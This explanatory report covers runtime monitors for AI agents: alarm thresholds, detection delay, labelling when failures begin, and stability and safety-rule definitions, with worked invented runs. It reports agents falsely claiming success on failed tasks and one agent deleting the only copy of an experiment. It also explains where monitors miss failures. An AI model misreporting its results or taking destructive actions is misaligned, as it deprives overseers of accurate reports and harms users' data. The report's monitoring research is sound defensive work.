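# Early detection of failures in AI agent runs: time-to-alarm, stability violations and when a monitor should fire

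## What a runtime monitor does and how its alarms are counted

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs a command, opens a file or clicks a button, reads the result, and chooses its next action. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the agent while it works and raises an alarm if the attempt seems to be going wrong. The alarm may stop the agent, undo some of its work or call a person. This is usually called real-time failure detection. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, defines it as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then either halts the agent or hands the matter to a human.

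People build monitors that sit outside the agent because an agent may not report its own failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. In the 71 failures, it never declared failure, and it ended 64 of them by claiming success. These results cover only one agent on one benchmark.

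### A run that starts to loop

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it consists of steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, counts a step as one turn containing one piece of reasoning, one action and the result of that action. In the invented run below, a user has asked a coding agent to repair a date-parsing function.

| Step | What the agent does | Result | Repeats so far |
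|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Lists files, runs the tests, opens the parser, edits it | One test fails before the edit | 0 |
| 6 | Runs the tests again | Still one failure, with a new message about `tz_offset` | 0 |
| 7 | Searches the code for `tz_offset` | No matches | 0 |
| 8 | Same search | No matches | 1 |
| 9 | Same search | No matches | 2 |
| 10 | Same search | No matches | 3 |
| 11–13 | Same search, three more times | No matches | 4, 5, 6 |
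| 14 | Reports that the bug is fixed | – | 6 |

The last column uses the definition of a loop from *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. Running the tests twice does not count as a loop because the second result was new. The search at step 7 was sensible, but the agent gets no new information from step 8 on.

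At each step, a runtime monitor has only the prefix, the part of the run up to that step, whereas a reader of the whole table can see where the run went wrong. After step 9, the prefix contains two repeats, but the agent might still move on at step 10. A real-time monitor therefore cannot use anything that depends on later steps, including the total length of the run.

### Score, threshold and first alarm

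After every step the monitor turns the prefix into one number, the score, with higher values meaning that the run looks more like a failure. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ are the steps so far, the score is *s*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). The user fixes a threshold θ, and the first alarm comes at the first step whose score exceeds it:

*T*(θ) = min { *t* : *s*ₜ > θ }, with *T*(θ) = ∞ if the score never exceeds θ.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) defines the alarm time this way for language-model agents. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way for robot policies and adds the convention about infinity.

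If the score is the repeat count, the first alarm comes at step 10 with θ = 2 and at step 13 with θ = 5. With θ = 6, there is no alarm.

Definitions of a loop set different thresholds for repetition. OpenHands, a software platform for coding agents, has a loop monitor that is on by default and can halt the agent. According to OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, the monitor flags a run after four identical pairs of action and result, which is step 10 in the example. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines repetitive action as using the same tool with the same arguments for three or more turns in a row, regardless of the result, and found it in 28.9% of samples from one model. The example meets that definition at step 9. Chen and colleagues label a run as looping from the first repeat, which is step 8. The last two definitions were used to describe finished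 runs, not to trigger alarms.

A repeat count is one of the simplest scores, and it can only catch failures that involve repetition. Dubey's monitor uses the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its own words and the record of tool use, but looping was still among the failures it caught best. Across nine collections of runs, it detected 48% to 100% of loops but at most 20% of the cases in which the agent had received the wrong document.

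### From single alarms to rates

Judging a monitor requires many runs, each labeled as failing or healthy, where healthy means free of the failure in question. Assigning those labels and marking the onset, when a failure begins, is a separate problem. Suppose there are twelve runs. Four of them, A, B, C and D, fail, with highest scores of 9, 6, 4 and 0 respectively. Run B is the one in the table above. Run D relies on a false assumption made at an early step and never repeats anything. The eight healthy runs have highest scores of 5, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The run that scored 5 repeatedly checked whether a slow build server had finished, got "pending" each time, and then completed the task.

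A run contains an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so for this kind of counting the highest score is all one needs to keep. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, score customer-service runs by their highest step score for much the same reason: a run is only as normal as its least normal step. At θ = 2 the twelve runs fall out like this:

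| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failing run | 3 detections | 1 miss |
| Healthy run | 2 false alarms | 6 correct silences |

Each run counts once, no matter how many times its score crosses the threshold. The detection rate is the share of failing runs with an alarm, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs with an alarm, 2 of 8, or 25%. Precision is the share of alarms raised on failing runs, 3 of 5, or 60%.

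The two false alarms are realistic. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports repeated steps in 44 of 134 runs on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and only 30 of those 44 runs failed. An alarm on every run with a repeated step would therefore have had a precision of 68%. On MapReader, another benchmark in the same study, 61 of the 64 runs with repeated steps failed, which gives a precision of 95%. Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, against 33.4% of runs without a loop. A loop is thus evidence of failure, but the strength of that evidence varies a good deal between tasks.

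Unlike the other two rates, precision depends on how common failure is. A third of the invented runs fail, and the monitor's precision is 60%. Suppose the same monitor, which catches 75% of failures and raises false alarms on 25% of successful runs, were used on 2,000 runs of which only 100 fail. It would catch 75 failures and raise 475 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 14%. *trajectory-judge* (2026) makes this calculation for language models that grade finished runs. One grader, told to check every step, raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would be 1.00 at that observed rate, but 0.55 if its true false-alarm rate were 3.6%, which 100 clean runs are too few to rule out. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that where failures are rare, such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace the review.

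All these figures are for one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The four failing runs and eight healthy runs form 32 pairs. A and B each score higher than all eight healthy runs, C scores higher than seven, and D scores higher than none but ties with four, which adds 2. The total is 8 + 8 + 7 + 2 = 25, so AUROC is 25/32, or about 0.78, where 0.5 would be chance and 1 a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing two scoring methods, but a deployed monitor runs at a single threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that any particular threshold is acceptable.

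### Identical tables, different alarms

A second monitor uses the same repeat count and threshold, but checks the count only once, at the last step of the run.

| Failing run | Length in steps | First alarm, monitor 1 | First alarm, monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| C | 22 | 11 | 22 |
| D | 18 | never | never |

Because the count never falls during a run, both monitors flag the same five runs. Their detections, misses, false alarms, precision and AUROC are identical. But the first monitor's alarms come with 36 of the 66 steps in runs A, B and C remaining, while the second's come with none remaining. An alarm at any step of a failing run counts as a detection, so the run-level table would not even show that a monitor had fired by luck before anything went wrong.

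*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies, includes one that counts the steps since the robot last made progress. The monitor's AUROC was 0.979 before correction for episode length, but its alarms came late relative to the period when recovery was still possible, which limited how much execution time stopping could save.

An early alarm can save computation. Zhao and colleagues marked the step in each failed coding run after which they saw no correct recovery, and found that 82% of failed runs continued past it without real progress. In about a quarter of failed runs, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps. Chen and colleagues, working with a small model on coding-style tasks, found that runs with loops used 10.5 more actions and 11,000 more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than runs without them. Stopping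 a run at the alarm avoids some of this wasted computation, but also stops some runs that would have succeeded.

Detecting a failure in time to repair the run is harder. In the same coding runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, though 43.9% of the errors left three or more steps. A monitor that needs several steps of evidence will often raise its alarm after the point of no return, when the alarm may still save money but is unlikely to save the task.

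Partnership on AI's report ties the need for real-time detection to the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do, such as choosing tools freely or keeping memory across sessions. The report rates scheduling and summarising as low-stakes, and access to sensitive financial data or the power to alter critical code as high-stakes. Payments, deleted records and sent messages count as irreversible, whereas work in a test environment can be undone. Two alarms with the same one-step delay therefore differ greatly in value if one follows a harmless search and the other a bank transfer. For that reason the report recommends layered controls, some of which act before an action takes place. Srikumar, the report's first-named author, adds in a later article, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*,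 that relying on constraints alone assumes failures can be predicted, and that monitoring is for those that can't.

Developers have begun to rely on this kind of monitoring for their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restored limited internal access to a paused model after adding a monitor. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, which the user may resume after a false alarm.

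### Earlier alarms and more false ones

If early alarms are so valuable, why not lower the threshold? Any step whose score exceeds a high threshold also exceeds a lower one. Lowering θ therefore never delays the first alarm in any run, and it never loses a detection. By the same logic every healthy run that raised an alarm before still raises one, and others may join it, so the false-alarm rate can only stay the same or rise. Monitor 1 on the twelve invented runs gives:

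| Threshold | First alarm in run B | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | step 13 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | step 10 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 0 | step 8 | 75% | 50% | 43% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 catches no further failures, because run D never repeats a call and so triggers no alarm at any threshold. The alarm in run B fires two steps earlier, but the number of false alarms doubles.

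Real monitors show the same trade-off. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tried two thresholds on runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The higher threshold gave 100% precision and caught 11.3% of failures, while the lower one gave 86.4% precision and caught 85.2%. However, the paper also reports a lift of only 1.02 for its monitor on this data, which probably means that its alarms did little better than an alarm on every run.

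Kumar and colleagues report results for three thresholds on their desktop agent. As the threshold fell, the detection rate rose from 28% to 42% to 61%, and the false-alarm rate from 2.4% to 6.6% to 15.9%. With 71 failures and 290 successes, these rates imply a precision of roughly 74%, 61% and 48%. Among detected failures, the median warning before the end of the run fell from 42 steps to 31 to 19. Lowering the threshold cannot delay the alarm in any single run, so the median fell because the lower thresholds brought in failures that the monitor could catch only near their end.

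Bhardwaj and colleagues balance false alarms against delay by minimising the false-alarm rate plus λ times the average detection time on failed runs. λ is the increase in the false-alarm rate that counts as much as one extra step of average delay. It has to be chosen for the agent's task, because no property of the score determines it. A small λ is acceptable for an agent that drafts summaries in a test environment, but probably not for one that sends payments.

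## Labelling which runs failed and when the failure began

The twelve invented runs came with labels. In a real evaluation, someone has to decide which runs failed. They must also decide when each failure began if they want to judge whether an alarm was early or late.

### Four events in one run

In run B, discussed earlier, a coding agent kept repeating one search. At step 2 the agent misreads the test output and assumes the failing dates are in American format, but it corrects itself at step 4. At step 5 it edits the code to pass the dates to an outside library that needs a setting called `tz_offset`. The project's own code never mentions that setting, so the later searches find nothing. The agent may take at most 16 steps, and after step 12 too few remain to undo the edit and try something else. At step 14 it reports that the bug is fixed, but the tests fail.

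With its threshold at 2, the first monitor raised its alarm at step 10.

| Reference event | Step | The alarm at step 10 comes |
|---|---|---|
| First error: the earliest wrong step, whether or not it matters later | 2 | 8 steps after |
| Decisive step: the step that cost the agent its success | 5 | 5 steps after |
| Point of no return: the step after which success is no longer realistic | 12 | 2 steps before |
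| Final failed outcome | 14 | 4 steps before |

An alarm at step 3 would be prompt if the failure began with the first error, but premature if it began with the decisive step. If the monitor is only meant to catch loops, the failure began with the first repeat at step 8, and the alarm at step 10 was two steps late. A detection delay is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which event counts as the onset.

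The first error is often harmless. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs, more than seven per run. The agents later repaired 62% of these errors, excluding the one critical error in each run.

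The decisive step is harder to define. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if the run would have succeeded had that action and every later one been correct, and it selects the earliest such error. Taken literally, this definition makes almost any mistake decisive, because a flawless agent could rescue most runs that have not yet done irreversible damage. In practice, the people labelling the runs use their judgement to pick the mistake that looks most serious.

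### Test results

Running the task's own tests is the easiest way to label a run, and the result is usually repeatable. But a run can pass its tests even though something went wrong. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run was still scored as solved. That label is correct for evaluating a monitor that predicts task failure, but the run should count as a failure when evaluating a monitor meant to catch destructive actions, so the evaluator also needs a label for the violation itself.

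Test results also don't show when a failure began. They mark run B as failed, but the failure could have begun at step 2, 5 or 8.

### Labels from human readers

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from failures of 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Three experts produced 184 labels, each naming the responsible agent and the decisive step. They spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per label. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then settled these by discussion.

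Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two annotators in Rahman and colleagues' study reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first mistake. The three annotators in Qi and colleagues' study reached 0.91 on customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs that averaged 120. In about 8% of the coding runs, no two annotators agreed, so the dataset has no usable label for them. Leaving such runs out probably makes a benchmark easier than the traffic a deployed monitor would see.

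Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong, because they all read the same text with the same hindsight and none of them can see what the agent would have done if it had carried on from a given step.

### Labels from model judges

A language model can read the run instead. Each commercial model that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested as a judge in *AgentForesight* cost less than half a cent per call. But the best method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried on Who&When identified only 14.2% of decisive steps, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

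That figure is now out of date. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to represent each step in a way that helps find the cause, reports 45.4% on the part of Who&When built from automatically generated systems and 33.3% on the part built from a hand-made one. Qi and colleagues' method scored 48.4% and 22.4%. Simply asking Claude Opus 4.6 gave 46.8% and 27.6% in the same tests, so much of the gain since 2025 may come from better general models. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on other runs from the dataset and reached 38.1% on the generated part. They found that judges often blame agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, where an earlier mistake first becomes visible.

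Long runs remain much harder than those in the generated part of Who&When, which average only nine steps. On coding runs of about 120 steps, the best method in Qi and colleagues' comparison identified the exact step 24.4% of the time. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with human labels. Their own method reached 24.1%, against 13.2% for the best existing one. The strongest of the six judges that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

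Even these percentages need a baseline. Naagarajan and Streif show that on their customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, is right 67% to 96% of the time. They propose reporting only the gain over the best such rule. Several published systems still have a clear advantage over this baseline on other datasets, but the methods tested on runs where the agent gave up show no gain over it.

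Using several judges helps less than one might hope. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had four OpenAI models judge 57 coding runs. The two from the GPT-6 family gave the same answer on 52 runs, so their agreement adds little evidence. The best-matched pair from different model lines agreed on only 21. The GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Successful runs can contain real mistakes, but a human who read the same ten found a mistake in only one.

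### Injected faults and AFTraj-2K

An evaluator who puts the fault into a run knows when it began. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used this method for most of the failures in AFTraj-2K, a dataset of 1,158 safe and 1,114 unsafe multi-agent runs on maths, coding, and research and question-answering tasks. The runs are short, averaging 11.5 turns.

To be labelled safe, a run had to pass three checks: the final answer matched the reference, no tool call failed, and a model judge rated every turn as consistent with its stated goal. A final step removed 50 of the 411 coding runs that had passed, because the agent responsible for testing had never run the tests itself.

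To make an unsafe run, the procedure takes a safe one, picks a step at random and introduces a fault from a fixed list, such as a calculation error or a skipped verification. If the run still succeeds, the procedure discards it. If the run fails, the procedure labels the chosen step as the start of the failure. All 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 maths failures were made this way.

Most failures on the research and question-answering tasks happened naturally, and GPT-5.4 labelled them. Five calls each propose a decisive step, then three more check whether each proposed error exists, is substantive, is decisive and is the earliest. At least two of these three must accept a label on all four points. This is stricter than a simple vote, but GPT-5.4 makes all eight calls, so a misreading it makes consistently can go uncaught. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the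 critical step in 28.6% of one part of Who&When and 13.8% of the other when asked for it directly. It is uncertain how much the extra checks improve on this.

Injecting faults introduces its own bias. The list of faults and the random choice of step affect when failures occur, and discarding the recovered runs removes the errors that agents repair. A detector may also learn to recognise the planted text. *ReCast* reaches 84.1% on AFTraj-2K, far above its results on Who&When. Short runs and artificial faults could both contribute to that gap.

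The dataset is for training and testing auditors, which are monitors that raise an alarm and predict the decisive step. The main score, Exact-F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision in identifying the labelled step. For example, if an auditor raises alarms on 80 of 100 unsafe runs and correctly identifies the labelled step in 60 of them, its recall is 60/100, or 60%, and its precision is 60/80, or 75%. Its Exact-F1 is therefore about 67%. A second score, absolute step shift, is the average distance between the predicted and labelled steps, over unsafe runs with an alarm.

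Neither score counts alarms on safe runs. An auditor that interrupted every safe run could have the same Exact-F1 as one that interrupted none, so the false-alarm rate has to be reported too, as it is in *AgentForesight*. The scores also don't measure delay, because both use the step that the auditor names. An alarm at step 10 that correctly blames step 5 scores as well as one raised at step 5. The step shift is an absolute value, so naming a step three too early counts the same as naming one three too late.

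### Re-running the agent from saved prefixes

Shen and colleagues replaced the reader with an experiment. They restored the agent to an intermediate step of a failed run, let it continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate estimates what they call the prefix value:

*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(success | history *h*ₜ, this agent, remaining budget *B* − *t*),

where *h*ₜ is everything that happened up to step *t* and *B* is the step limit. For run B the values might look like this:

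| After step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 |

The misreading at step 2 did not lower the agent's chance of success. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in that chance. In this run it is step 5, which removed 0.35 of the initial 0.60. The point of no return is the first step from which the chance stays at or below a small limit. If the limit is 0.15, the point of no return is step 12. The onset is the first drop too large to attribute to random variation. A failure is called a cliff if one step accounts for at least half the total loss, as step 5 does, and an erosion otherwise.

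For the real study, the agent ran 150 software tasks eight times each, with a limit of 100 steps. The researchers kept only failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times out of eight, because the chance of success can't fall on a task the agent never solves. They then re-executed the recorded commands and checked that every result matched the original. About a quarter of the runs did not reproduce, which left 47 failed runs.

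The researchers first ran eight continuations from each regular checkpoint in a run, with checkpoints five steps apart at the start. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two checkpoints, they ran more continuations to locate the drop more precisely, then raised the number of continuations to 32 at the steps on either side of the largest drop. They required the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance of success to be below 0.15 at the point of no return. Twenty-four continuations with no successes meet this requirement because they give a bound of about 0.10.

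The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was reading files and settling on a wrong diagnosis. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. Zhao and colleagues, reading coding runs in hindsight, put the typical gap at one step. The agents and definitions differ, but readers may tend to notice an error only once it is nearly too late to fix.

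The four judges' answers on the 47 failed runs fell as follows, with those of one human annotator who read 30 of the runs:

| Position of the labelled mistake | Four judges | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the decisive drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| Answered "no mistake" | 26 | 7 |

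Shen and colleagues also measured the chance of success directly before and after 95 of the steps that judges had labelled. The measured chance did not drop at 64 of these steps, and it dropped by 0.2 or more at only four. Some small drops will have gone unnoticed, because with as few as 16 continuations on each side, the difference can have a standard error of nearly 0.18. A second, weaker agent gave similar results over 60 runs, with a median decisive step at 27% and 14 of 240 judge answers matching the decisive step.

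The judges were asked for the first mistake, which need not be decisive, so their disagreement with the prefix values does not show that the prefix values are right and the judges wrong. The prefix-value method also has trouble finding the exact step. In simulations on curves with a known largest drop, it recovered the exact step in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%. Thirty of the 47 failures were erosions, where no single step accounts for much of the loss. The point of no return is more dependable because it uses a bound rather than a comparison of several noisy drops.

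Prefix values also depend on the agent and the step limit. When each restart gave the run its full budget again, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of ten runs. Labelling also takes a lot of compute, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run. An evaluator could reasonably label a small sample this way and use it to check labels that take less compute.

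Replay takes far less work where success depends only on the state of a database. Naagarajan and Streif applied the correct actions to the database after each of the agent's changes, to find the first change that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, so no action marks the start of the failure. By convention, those runs are labelled at the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run. This explains why always naming the last step scored so well.

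### False success

Run B ended with a claim that the bug was fixed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and compares what agents claim with what the environment records. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, 1,730 failed. Advani used text patterns in the agents' closing messages to label 616 of these failures as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. A human check of 200 labels from the two clear categories confirmed 91.5% of them, but it left the ambiguous fifth of failures unresolved.

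The rate of false success depends heavily on the setting. False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents write their own verdict into a database, so the label does not depend on interpreting a message. Agents had reported success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs there (75.8%). That count excludes runs without a verdict and agent designs that always report success.

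Outcome labels have to come from the environment, because labels based on the agent's own claims count many failures as successes. In the airline tasks, 1,404 runs succeeded and about 177 were false successes, where the agent claimed success but had failed. A monitor that flagged all 177 and no real successes would have a false-alarm rate of zero, but measured against the agents' claims, its rate would appear to be 177/1,581, or 11%. Asking a model whether the task succeeded is not a safe substitute. No combination of judge and prompt that Advani tried exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on the customer-service runs, because confident closing messages misled the judges.

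When an agent falsely reports success, a correct outcome label marks the run as failed but doesn't show when the failure began. The false claim appears in the last message, but the cause may be a wrong action much earlier or an action the agent never took. If the evaluator treats the last message as the start of the failure, every alarm early enough to be useful counts as premature.

### What outcome labels alone can support

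An evaluator who knows reliably which runs failed, but not when the failures began, can still report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, AUROC and the time from the first alarm to the end of the run. The median warning times that Kumar and colleagues reported for their desktop agent measure this time from alarm to end of run. They do not show how soon after a failure began the monitor fired, or whether anything had gone wrong by then.

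How long before the end an alarm comes also depends on when the agent stops. If run B had continued to its limit of 16 steps, the same alarm at step 10 would have come six steps before the end instead of four. In *LongRCA Bench*, the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. In a run with that gap, an alarm 20 steps before the end would still come 28 steps after the root cause.

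## Defining violations: safety rules, stability conditions and violation rates

A violation is an event in which a run breaks a stated condition, whether or not the task then fails. The condition may be a safety rule, such as a ban on emailing customer records outside the company, or a stability condition, which requires some measure of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of tokens it uses per turn, to stay within bounds. The first step of a violation is usually clear, which is often not true of a failure. If an agent breaks the email rule, the violation happens at the step that sends the email, and anyone with the rule and the log can find it.

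Broken safety rules, stability violations and task failures can each occur without the other two, as in these invented runs:

| What happens | Safety rule broken | Stability violation | Task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a correct summary to the right people, with raw customer records attached | Yes | No | No |
| The agent reads several long log files, which more than doubles its token use for three turns, and then fixes the bug | No | Yes | No |
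| The agent misunderstands a question, works at its usual pace and gives a wrong answer | No | No | Yes |

An evaluator has to say which of these events the monitor should catch, because a good detection rate for one is no evidence about the others.

### Safety rules that a program can check

Some rules depend on earlier events and their timing as well as the action itself. In an example from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent may export a record only if the user consented within the previous 24 hours. The user consents at hour 0, the agent exports at hours 12 and 48, the user consents again at hour 50, and the agent exports at hour 60. Only the export at hour 48 is a violation, although all three exports are the same action. A monitor that checked only whether the user had ever consented would miss this violation.

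The number of violations found depends on what the rules can express. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) checked 18 simulated medical-evacuation runs and found violations at six points in time. A second program, whose rules omitted elapsed time, found only five. It missed the point where every clearance was in place but too much time had passed.

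Rates cause a similar difficulty. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that a simple logic of past events can express "an alarm follows within *k* steps of drift" but not a limit on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window, because it cannot do arithmetic.

### What "stability" means

"Stability violation" has no agreed definition. In control engineering, one common definition is that a system is stable if its state stays within bounds as long as the disturbances acting on it are bounded. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of systems that use language models for control, applies this idea by treating the model's errors as the disturbance.

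*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) instead defines an agent as stable if its expected progress toward the goal does not decrease. An agent that repeats one harmless search forever could pass this test, since its progress would stay constant.

That definition also needs a measure of progress. The chance of success from the current step, which Shen and colleagues estimated by re-running agents, cannot be that measure because every agent would pass, good or bad. The chance is already an average over everything the agent might do next, so its expected value after the next step equals its current value.

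### Bounded prediction error and bounded drift

A Kalman filter tracks something that changes, such as an aircraft's position, by repeatedly predicting the next measurement and then correcting itself. The gap between measurement and prediction is the innovation. Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, applies this to agents. At step *t* the agent expects evidence *ŷ*ₜ and receives evidence *y*ₜ, and the monitor computes:

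- innovation: *ν*ₜ = *y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ
- innovation energy: *e*ₜ = *ν*ₜ² / *S*
- drift score: *D*ₜ(*H*) = (*e*ₜ + *e*ₜ₋₁ + … + *e*ₜ₋*H*₊₁) / *H*

*S* is a scaling constant from undisturbed runs, and *H* is the number of recent steps in the average. With *S* = 0.04 and *H* = 3, an innovation of 0.2 has an energy of 1, so three in a row give a drift score of 1. If the next innovation is 0.4, its energy is 4 and the score rises to 2. A second innovation of 0.4 raises the score to 3. Because of the averaging, a single large innovation raises the score less than several in a row.

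Or calls a system runtime stable if there are constants *B*, *B*_d and *δ*, with *δ* between 0 and 1, such that at every step

Pr(*e*ₜ ≤ *B*) ≥ 1 − *δ* and Pr(*D*ₜ(*H*) ≤ *B*_d) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

Taken literally, this definition rules out very little. In Or's experiment the innovation is one minus a cosine similarity, which can never exceed 2, so every run meets the definition if the constants are large enough. A run can violate the condition only once someone fixes the constants in advance. Or's monitor does this by setting its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of drift scores from undisturbed runs.

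The experiment used 120 question-answering episodes of 30 steps each, with a simple test agent whose internal state was a vector. From step 5 on, the search tool returned real passages that answered a different question. The monitor detected drift in 79.2% of episodes, on average 7.81 steps after the switch. The agent then tried to recover by changing how it searched, by giving new evidence less weight, or by returning to an earlier state. Its drift score returned to within bounds in only 3% of the detected cases, about three episodes.

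Or warns that runtime stability does not imply correctness. In the experiment, for example, a comparison agent with no recovery mechanism adapted to the irrelevant passages. Its predictions came to match what it was reading, so its innovation fell even as it moved further from the original question. The drift threshold flagged only 7% of that agent's episodes. A monitor based on prediction error can thus miss an agent because the agent has fully accepted bad evidence.

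### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an index for teams of language-model agents that work together over many interactions. It combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability, in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similar answers to equivalent inputs |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice and order of tools |
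| Coordination | 0.25 | How often the agents agree |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Answer length, new kinds of error, human corrections |

The index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions, and the alarm fires when the index falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows. Run B has only 14 steps, so it would end before it had a score.

Because of the weights, serious problems can also go undetected. If all three measures of behavioural boundaries fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and the alarm would not fire. A total breakdown in tool use would lower the index to exactly 0.75, which is still not below the threshold. Response consistency is the only group that could trigger the alarm on its own.

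All of Rath's data come from 847 simulated workflows, and the simulation's settings determine which outputs count as correct. The paper reports that task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, but these figures describe the simulation, not working agents. The 0.75 threshold is therefore a proposal that still needs to be tested on real runs.

### Growth in token use

The software package *state-harness* defines stability in terms of token use. It compares the tokens used in each turn with a baseline from the first three turns. If the ratio stays above 2 for three turns in a row and the run has used at least 8,000 tokens, the package stops the run with an error named `StabilityViolation`. The name comes from Lyapunov theory, in which engineers prove a system stable by finding an energy-like quantity that does not grow as the system moves. The connection is an analogy,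 according to the package's documentation.

The only results are the developer's own. They cover 37 coding tasks, with three trials of each for the share solved and one trial for the amount of search:

| Condition | Tasks solved | Search nodes explored |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44.1% | 945 |
| Plain budget cap | 45.9% | 876 |
| Full package | 40.5% | 580 |

The package also compresses the agent's history and checks for changes of topic, though the growth monitor alone accounted for most of the saving, at 620 nodes. In *I Used Lyapunov Stability Theory to Monitor LLM Agents*, a post about the tests, vishal-dehurdle acknowledges that a plain cap solves about as many tasks and argues that the monitor's real value is in diagnosing failures. The developer attributes the differences in tasks solved to random variation. That may be right, but the reported 95% interval for the package against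 the cap runs from no loss to a loss of 10.8 percentage points, so the package could actually solve fewer tasks.

The claim of zero false alarms in 1,886 shorter runs is weaker than it sounds, because the monitor could not have fired in 1,136 of them. It needs three turns for a baseline and three more for an alarm, and those runs had at most five turns. The other 750 were customer-service runs, 450 of which used some version of the monitor. By the developer's figures, 202 of those 450 failed, and the monitor raised no alarm in any of them. The lack of alarms shows that these agents did not have runaway token use, but not that they were working properly.

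### Expected decrease

The most precise stability condition comes from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. A supermartingale certificate is a function *f* of the system's state that must, among other conditions, satisfy

E[*f*(*X*ₜ₊₁) | *X*ₜ] − *f*(*X*ₜ) ≤ *l*(*X*ₜ),

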